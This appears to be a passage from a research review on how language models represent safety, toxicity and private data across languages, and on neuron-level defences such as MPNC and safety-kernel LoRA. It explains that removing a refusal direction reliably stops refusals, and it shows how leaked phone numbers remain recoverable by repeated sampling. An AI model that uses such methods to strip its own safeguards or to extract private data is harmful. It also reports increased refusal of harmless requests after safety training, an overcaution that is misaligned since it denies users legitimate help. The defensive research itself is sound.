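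The team then used the features as a detector that labels a text toxic if any of them activates. In English, this rule reached an F1 score above 0.90, where a score of 1 means that it misses no toxic texts and flags no others. The features found in English also worked well in Russian and French, but less well in Arabic and Chinese, and especially poorly in Amharic. Toxicity features thus seem to be partly shared across languages, and a set limited to those that work in all 13 languages would leave out many that work in 12.

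In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 with five languages from the same collection of texts. They trained classifiers on all the features instead of choosing ten. The classifiers did best in the language they were trained on, with an F1 of up to 0.99 in English. Those trained on English did moderately worse in the other languages.

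A toxicity detector can transfer between languages even if they don't share a concept of toxicity, because related languages have similar swear words and people use English insults when writing in many other languages. Removing texts that contain these shared words would show how much of the transfer depends on them.

### Is English the hub?

*Who Transfers Safety?* concludes that other languages lack safety defences of their own and depend on the neurons they share with English. Upadhyaya and Sikdar find almost the opposite. Of their eight languages, English shares the fewest safety features with the others. In late layers, English's highest Jaccard overlap with any other language is 0.033 in Llama, 0.125 in Qwen and 0.042 in Gemma.

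English appears as the hub partly because *Who Transfers Safety?* looks for overlap only between each language's neurons and the English ones. The study also reports that models answer fewer harmful requests in languages that share more neurons with English. But a language with plenty of training data probably shares more neurons with every other such language, not just English. Repeating the analysis with Chinese in place of English would show whether the relationship is particular to English.

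The isolation of English could also be partly an artefact of the autoencoders' training data. Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained the autoencoders for Llama and Qwen largely on the Pile, which is mostly English text. An autoencoder trained on so much English may learn many narrow features for English and broader ones that several other languages share. English would then look isolated even if the model represented it no differently from other languages.

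Differences in peak layer may add to the effect in Llama. The English harm signal peaks at layer 19, while those of the other seven languages peak between layers 26 and 31. Comparing all languages at the same late layer therefore measures English past its peak and the others near theirs. This can't explain the result in Gemma, where English peaks at layer 40 and most other languages at layer 39.

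A third possibility is that harmful answers are rarer in English, which would make the choice of English features noisier. Gemma's results give some reason to doubt this, because its Arabic and Indonesian harm features had a Jaccard overlap of 0.260 in late layers even though it answered only 4.71% of Arabic requests harmfully in a held-out test.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) gives neither account much support. It uses a single direction for each language instead of a set of components. As *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) explains, researchers average the model's activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and subtract:

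r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

They do this at every layer and keep the direction r that best separates the two kinds of prompt. To remove it, they subtract from each vector h its component along r. If r points along the first axis, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Removing the right direction reliably stops the model from refusing.

The 2025 study removed the English direction while the model answered harmful requests in other languages, then repeated the test with directions from three non-English languages. According to Upadhyaya and Sikdar's summary, the English direction worked in 14 languages, and the directions for different languages were nearly parallel. If so, English shares much the same direction with the other languages, and one of them should be able to provide it instead.

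This can be true even if English shares none of its top five features. Suppose each language's direction is made up of 1,000 shared features of strength 1 and five features of strength 3 that are unique to that language, all perpendicular to one another. The Jaccard overlap of the top five is 0, but the cosine between two languages' directions is 1,000 / 1,045, or 0.96. The cosine includes every component, so it reflects the many weaker shared features that a comparison of only the strongest few can miss.

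| Study | What it compares | Result for English |
|---|---|---|
| *Who Transfers Safety?* | Attention neurons of each language with those of English | Other languages depend on neurons they share with English |
| *When Safety Speaks a Language* | The five strongest safety features per layer, in every pair of languages | English shares the fewest |
| *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* | One average direction per language | The English direction works in other languages |
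| *Qwen-Scope* | The ten strongest toxicity features per layer | English features work well in some languages and poorly in others |

The choice of languages also explains some of the disagreement. The claim about refusal directions covers languages in which the model already refuses most harmful requests, whereas *Who Transfers Safety?* is mainly about languages in which it often fails to refuse them. The 2026 study extends the question to low-resource languages and notes that what a model should refuse can vary with culture and law, so a single refusal direction may not be desirable everywhere.

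These differences explain how the results can be consistent with each other, but they don't settle whether English has a special role. Settling that would require applying all the measures to one model with the same set of prompts, and trying each language in turn as the hub.

### Sharing in larger and better-trained models

Work on grammar and ordinary concepts gives stronger evidence that models can share representations between languages. Brinkmann and colleagues looked for features involved in grammatical concepts such as gender and tense in 23 languages, using the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. For some concepts, the 32 most influential features overlapped by up to about 50% across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

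The researchers also trained classifiers to detect these concepts in a model's activations, then removed the features that at least two languages shared. In Llama, the classifiers' average performance fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the quarter of these features that the most languages shared lowered it to 67%, so a small group of widely shared features accounted for most of the drop. Llama and Aya had similar overlap between languages, although Llama's training data were mostly English and Aya was designed for 23 languages, so sharing doesn't seem to require a balanced mix of languages.

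Models that do better on multilingual tests tend to have more shared neurons relative to language-specific ones. Chen and colleagues compared test scores with this ratio in 20 models and found an average correlation of 0.92 within groups of similar size from the same family. Some groups are very small, such as the 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. With only three models, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The same trend in several groups is more convincing. But newer models also have more and better training data, so the correlation doesn't show that sharing neurons improves multilingual ability.

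In the older models, switching off a shared neuron also did only about as much damage as switching off a language-specific one, and Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as superficial. Anthropic found a similar trend with model size in 2025, using features instead of neurons. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in its Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

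A single model can develop representations shared across languages during training. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) showed this in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, using saved versions of BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model. For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", they found the 500 neurons for each language that best distinguished sentences containing the concept from other sentences. By the end of training, any two languages shared about 83 of these 500 neurons on average, while two random sets of that size would share two or three. The overlap was highest in layers 10 to 17 of 24, and around these layers the input language was also harder to identify from the model's activations.

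To test what the neurons do, they set the "earthquake" neurons found with Spanish sentences to their typical values for that concept and let the model write without a prompt. When they did this after 10,000 training steps, the model wrote mostly in Spanish. After 400,000 steps, it wrote about earthquakes mostly in English. The neurons still represented the concept, but were no longer tied to Spanish. This is much better evidence for a shared representation than overlap alone.

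The shared representation may not be neutral between languages. Neurons found with Swahili sentences never led the model to write in Swahili, and the model strongly favoured English and Chinese, the two most common languages in its training data. This could mean that the shared concepts are biased towards those languages, or only that the model writes in them by default when the prompt doesn't suggest another.

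Nobody has published a similar test for privacy neurons, though it would be easy to run. Researchers could set the universal neurons to their typical values for phone-number questions and ask a model, in Spanish, about someone whose number it never learned. If it starts writing plausible but invented numbers, those neurons probably help produce phone numbers in general. To find a memory of one person's number that is shared across languages, researchers would need neurons selected for that person, and Dong's frequency rule tends to exclude those.

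## Using the split to reduce leakage and harmful answers

A developer can change the universal set, one language's full set, or the union of all the sets. The universal set is the smallest, and the developer can use it without knowing the language of the question. A full set also includes components that the model uses in only some languages, but the developer needs a separate set for each language. The union covers every language tested but changes more of the model.

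Developers switch the components off to reduce leakage. To reduce harmful answers, they strengthen the components instead, usually by training them further.

### Switching off privacy neurons

Dong and colleagues call their defence Multilingual Privacy Neuron Control (MPNC). For a question in Spanish, it switches off the full Spanish set, including the universal neurons. They compared it with DEPN and the later APNEAP. Like DEPN, APNEAP locates neurons using only English texts, but it gives them different activations instead of setting them to zero. The table shows averages over six languages.

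| | LLaMA 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRR, no defence | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| MRR, DEPN | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| MRR, APNEAP | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| MRR, MPNC | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Perplexity, no defence | 22.71 | 16.92 | 16.23 |
| Perplexity, DEPN | 25.82 | 18.45 | 17.55 |
| Perplexity, APNEAP | 24.13 | 17.35 | 16.91 |
| Perplexity, MPNC | 25.39 | 17.67 | 17.76 |

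MPNC has the lowest average leakage in all three models. Its advantage over DEPN is almost entirely in languages other than English, where its mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is lower by 0.08, 0.11 and 0.05 in the three models. In English they are nearly equal, and DEPN is slightly better on LLaMA 3.1-8B (0.49 against 0.50). This is expected because both methods switch off neurons found with English text when the question is in English.

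Another experiment in the same paper casts some doubt on the size of MPNC's advantage over DEPN. Switching off 2,000 privacy neurons left an average MRR of 0.49 in Qwen and 0.54 in LLaMA 3.2-3B. MPNC reportedly reached 0.43 and 0.47 by switching off fewer neurons, since every language's full set in those models has fewer than 2,000. The paper doesn't explain how the 2,000 were chosen. If 0.54 is the better estimate for LLaMA 3.2-3B, DEPN protects that model more than MPNC does.

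Switching off only the universal neurons gave roughly 84%, 85% and 73% of MPNC's full reduction in the three models. A developer who can't reliably identify the language of a question could therefore do only this and still get most of the reduction.

MPNC raised average perplexity by 12%, 4% and 9%, and by more in some languages. LLaMA 3.2-3B's perplexity in Chinese rose 20%, from 17.76 to 21.37. APNEAP raised average perplexity the least, by 3 to 6%. MPNC improves how neurons are chosen and APNEAP improves how they are changed, so it would make sense to combine the two by applying APNEAP's replacement activations to each language's full set of neurons. Dong and colleagues did not test this combination.

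### Less exposed, but not removed

An MRR above 0.4 is still high. It could mean that the correct tokens usually rank second or third, or that about four in ten rank first and the rest far down the list.

Suppose a phone number has five tokens, and the model ranks each one second with a probability of 0.2. The model would never produce the number if it always picked the most likely token, but would do so about once in 3,100 answers if it sampled tokens according to their probabilities (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). Someone who can query the model thousands of times, or see the probabilities, could still recover the number.

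Switching neurons off also leaves the stored parameters unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the model can run it with the neurons on. MPNC therefore makes private data harder to extract, but it would not satisfy a person who wants the data erased.

Data deleted in one language can still be recoverable in another, so a developer has to check every language the model handles. Dong and colleagues tested MPNC only in the six languages they used to select its neurons. They could test whether MPNC also reduces leakage in other languages by selecting the universal neurons using five of the six and measuring leakage in the sixth.

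### Training only the chosen components

Xie and colleagues used their universal set, the safety kernel, to decide which parts of a model to train. They started from LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a small correction from two narrow matrices, A and B. They then blocked the correction everywhere except at the chosen coordinates. For an input u, the output is

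h = Wu + M ⊙ (α/r) BAu.

M is a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each chosen coordinate, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The constant r is the width of the narrow matrices, and α is a scaling factor. If the original output is (2, 1, 4), the correction is (0.5, −1, 0.3) and only the first coordinate is chosen, the new output is (2.5, 1, 4).

The training data were harmful requests in several languages, each paired with a safe answer. The table compares four choices of coordinates. Harmful-answer rates are averages over the six languages used to find the kernel. MMLU tests general knowledge, and MGSM tests school maths in several languages.

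| Coordinates trained | Qwen3-8B: harmful answers | MMLU | MGSM | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful answers | MMLU | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.40% | 72.6% | 56.0% | 26.51% | 67.8% | 47.0% |
| All (ordinary LoRA) | 5.50% | 71.3% | 44.4% | 4.71% | 65.9% | 38.1% |
| English set, same size as universal | 8.31% | 72.3% | 45.0% | 6.77% | 67.1% | 43.9% |
| Union of six sets | 6.35% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 4.87% | 67.2% | 46.2% |
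| Universal set | 7.52% | 72.4% | 58.0% | 5.30% | 67.0% | 46.1% |

Ordinary LoRA reduces harmful answers the most, but it lowers multilingual maths scores by 9 to 12 points. Training only the universal set avoids nearly all of that loss.

The universal set also does better than the English set of the same size, though the difference in harmful answers is small. With 315 test requests per language, the gap is about 15 answers out of 1,890 in Qwen, which could easily be chance, and 28 in Llama. The difference in maths is much clearer in Qwen, at 58.0% against 45.0%.

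The union gives fewer harmful answers than the universal set in both models, and its other scores are better or at most half a point worse. Xie and colleagues prefer the universal set because it is more compact, with 0.12% of the coordinates in Qwen compared with 1.35% for the union. But training few coordinates is meant to protect the model's other abilities, and the union protects them just as well on these two tests.

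They also tried a method that needs no training. They averaged the kernel's activations while the model wrote safe refusals in English and Chinese, multiplied the average by four, and added the result to the kernel's activations when the model answered in other languages. Harmful answers fell from 20.2% to 12.0% in Qwen3-8B but only from 36.0% to 30.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, so this is a much weaker defence than training.

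### Does it matter which neurons are trained?

The comparison above lacks a random set of equal size, but three related studies include one. *Who Transfers Safety?* trained the full set of English safety neurons in self-attention. Shi and colleagues trained safety neurons in models that read images and text. *One Anchor for All* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, trained neurons shared across languages and across both kinds of input. The Qwen3-VL figures below are for requests that are harmful mainly because of the image.

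| Study | Model | Before | Random neurons trained | Chosen neurons trained | Share of the fall achieved with random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Transfers Safety?* | Gemma-2-9B | 10.9% | 5.1% | 1.6% | 62% |
| *Who Transfers Safety?* | Qwen3-8B | 19.9% | 19.5% | 8.8% | 4% |
| *Who Transfers Safety?* | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5% | 13.1% | 2.2% | 63% |
| Shi and colleagues, *One Anchor for All* | Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.7% | 19.3% | 10.0% | 55% |
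| Shi and colleagues, earlier study | Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.7% | 7.7% | 6.2% | 94% |

Training the chosen neurons always works better, but in four of the five comparisons, training random neurons gives more than half of the benefit. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the training examples, regardless of which neurons are trained.

The last two rows use the same model and the same kind of test. In the study where random neurons did almost as well, the training data seem to have covered all ten languages tested. *One Anchor for All* trained on English alone, so the result had to carry over to the other nine, which may make choosing the right neurons matter more. However, this difference in training data doesn't explain the Qwen3-8B result, where random neurons barely helped even though the training data were multilingual.

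The studies are also less independent than their number suggests. Fei Shen is an author of all three and of *Safety Kernel*.

### Languages left out of the search

A defence is more useful if it also works in languages the developer had no data for. Xie and colleagues tested theirs in five languages they had not used to find the kernel: Vietnamese, Javanese, German, Japanese and Russian. Harmful answers fell from 14.41% to 8.95% in Qwen3-8B (a 38% reduction) and from 18.67% to 4.76% in Llama-3.1-8B (a 75% reduction). The reductions in the six original languages were 54% and 80%, so most of the benefit carried over.

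It is unclear how much of this is due to the universal set, because there are no results in these five languages for the English set, the union or ordinary LoRA. Any of them might have transferred as well.

In a stricter experiment, *Who Transfers Safety?* trained Llama-3.1-8B on all but one of the paper's languages, then tested it in the missing one, and repeated this for Thai, Afrikaans, Korean, Nepali and Bengali. Harmful answers fell by 61% to 89%. In Bengali, they fell from 65.7% to 12.8% on one test and from 72.9% to 15.2% on the other. The labels of the two tests appear to be swapped for some of the starting values, but the Bengali reduction is large either way.

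Shi and colleagues went further in *One Anchor for All* by training only on English. In Arabic, Finnish, Norwegian and Russian, which they had not used to find the neurons, the average rate of harmful answers to image-based requests fell from 35.2% to 13.0% in Qwen and from 23.0% to 5.5% in Llama. But the rate for Norwegian in Llama rose from 9.5% to 11.1%.

English-only training is not always this reliable. When *Who Transfers Safety?* trained its models on English data alone, harmful answers fell from 31.5% to 11.0% in Llama but rose from 10.9% to 23.5% in Gemma. *One Anchor for All* got better results, but its choice of neurons can't be the whole reason, because English-only LoRA without neuron selection also cut harmful answers in its Gemma model from 30.1% to 11.4%.

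### English as the anchor

*One Anchor for All* intersects each language's set with the English one, then takes the union of those intersections. If A = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} is the English set, and B = {1, 2, 3, 6, 7} and C = {1, 2, 4, 6, 8} are the sets for two other languages, the intersections are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}, and their union is {1, 2, 3, 4}. This is the English set without 5, the one component it shares with no other language.

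The researchers chose this form because a full intersection keeps shrinking as languages are added and might leave too few neurons to train, whereas their set can only grow. It still misses component 6, which B and C share with each other but not with English. In Qwen, English worked better as the anchor than the other languages they tried, which they attribute to stronger safety training in English.

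It is unclear whether an English anchor works better than a universal set. Xie and colleagues report that their method slightly beats *Who Transfers Safety?* on Llama, with 4.35% harmful answers against 4.41%. But *Who Transfers Safety?* reports 3.41% for its own method on the same test, which would reverse the ranking. The two papers' figures for that method match in English, Chinese and Korean but differ in Bengali, where Xie and colleagues give 10.03% and the original paper gives 6.03%. On Gemma, the universal set does better, at 1.35% against 2.78%. The two methods also train different parts of the model, so even a clear difference in results wouldn't show which way of choosing languages is better.

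An English anchor could impose English-speaking norms on other cultures, so *Who Transfers Safety?* recommends checking the results with people from those cultures. A universal set avoids the English anchor but only partly addresses this concern, because what a model learns to refuse depends mainly on the requests and answers in its training data. If those are translated from English, the model will learn English-speaking norms regardless of which neurons store them.

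Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse more harmless ones. In *One Anchor for All*, Gemma refused 4 of 218 harmless requests before training and 20 afterwards. It refused 16 after ordinary LoRA and 19 after full training, so training fewer neurons did not prevent the problem. Qwen showed no such increase.

### When an edit changes the language of the answer

Editing the features behind harmful answers can make a model less fluent in a language. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar switched off the five strongest harm features for Hindi in one layer during the first 100 tokens of each answer. The share of harmful answers fell from 27.2% to 8.2% in Llama, from 50.9% to 19.6% in Qwen and from 10.9% to 7.5% in Gemma. But only 76% of Llama's answers and 79% of Qwen's were still fully fluent, compared with 95% of Gemma's. The directions of the harm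 features and the Hindi features partly overlap in Llama and Qwen (decoder cosines of 0.52 and 0.54), but hardly overlap in Gemma.

In a second experiment, on Vietnamese requests, the researchers switched off the features that predict harmless answers in Vietnamese and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. They measured how many lines of each answer were still in Vietnamese.

| Model | Harmful answers before | After | Change in share of Vietnamese lines | Fully fluent answers |
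|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5% | 20.1% | −0.4 points | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.7% | 7.9% | −5.1 points | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.6% | 15.6% | −61.3 points | 64% |

Qwen largely stopped answering in Vietnamese. The researchers then repeated the Qwen test with features nearly perpendicular to the language features. The share of Vietnamese lines changed by only about 1 point, but harmful answers fell less, from 19.6% to 17.2%.

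They describe this as a trade-off between safety and language. The original features reduced harmful answers by about 1.6 points more than the language-neutral ones, but also left over a third of all answers less than fully fluent. Their automatic judge was told to count incoherent and repetitive answers as safe, so some of the extra safety could come from broken text.

Editing components found in only one language should pose the greatest risk to the output language, since these are the most likely to help the model write in that language. A component selected in all eight languages is unlikely to be specific to Vietnamese, for example. Limiting edits to universal components might therefore protect the output language, though the study tested only sets chosen for single languages. Developers can estimate the risk before editing by comparing the directions of the safety and language features.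 Once the features are known, this requires no generated text.

### Which set suits which aim

On current evidence, switching off a language's full set is the best way to reduce leakage in a language with good test data. The system has to recognise the language of each question, which is difficult if someone mixes Spanish and English. The union would cover mixed questions, but Dong and colleagues did not measure how switching it off affects leakage or perplexity. The universal set is a reasonable fallback when the language is unknown or has no data, provided the developer tests it in those cases.

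For safety training, the union looks like the best default among the sets compared. The universal set is better if the developer needs the smallest possible change to the model. An English set makes sense mainly when reliable safety data exist only in English, and the developer then needs to check its effects in every other language.

Neither MPNC nor training on the union requires separating universal from language-specific components, because both use whole sets. The separation matters more for a change meant for only one language. For example, a developer might want a model to recognise caste-based insults in Hindi without changing what it refuses in German. The developer would need components exclusive to Hindi and training examples written by Hindi speakers, and would have to check that answers in German stayed the same.
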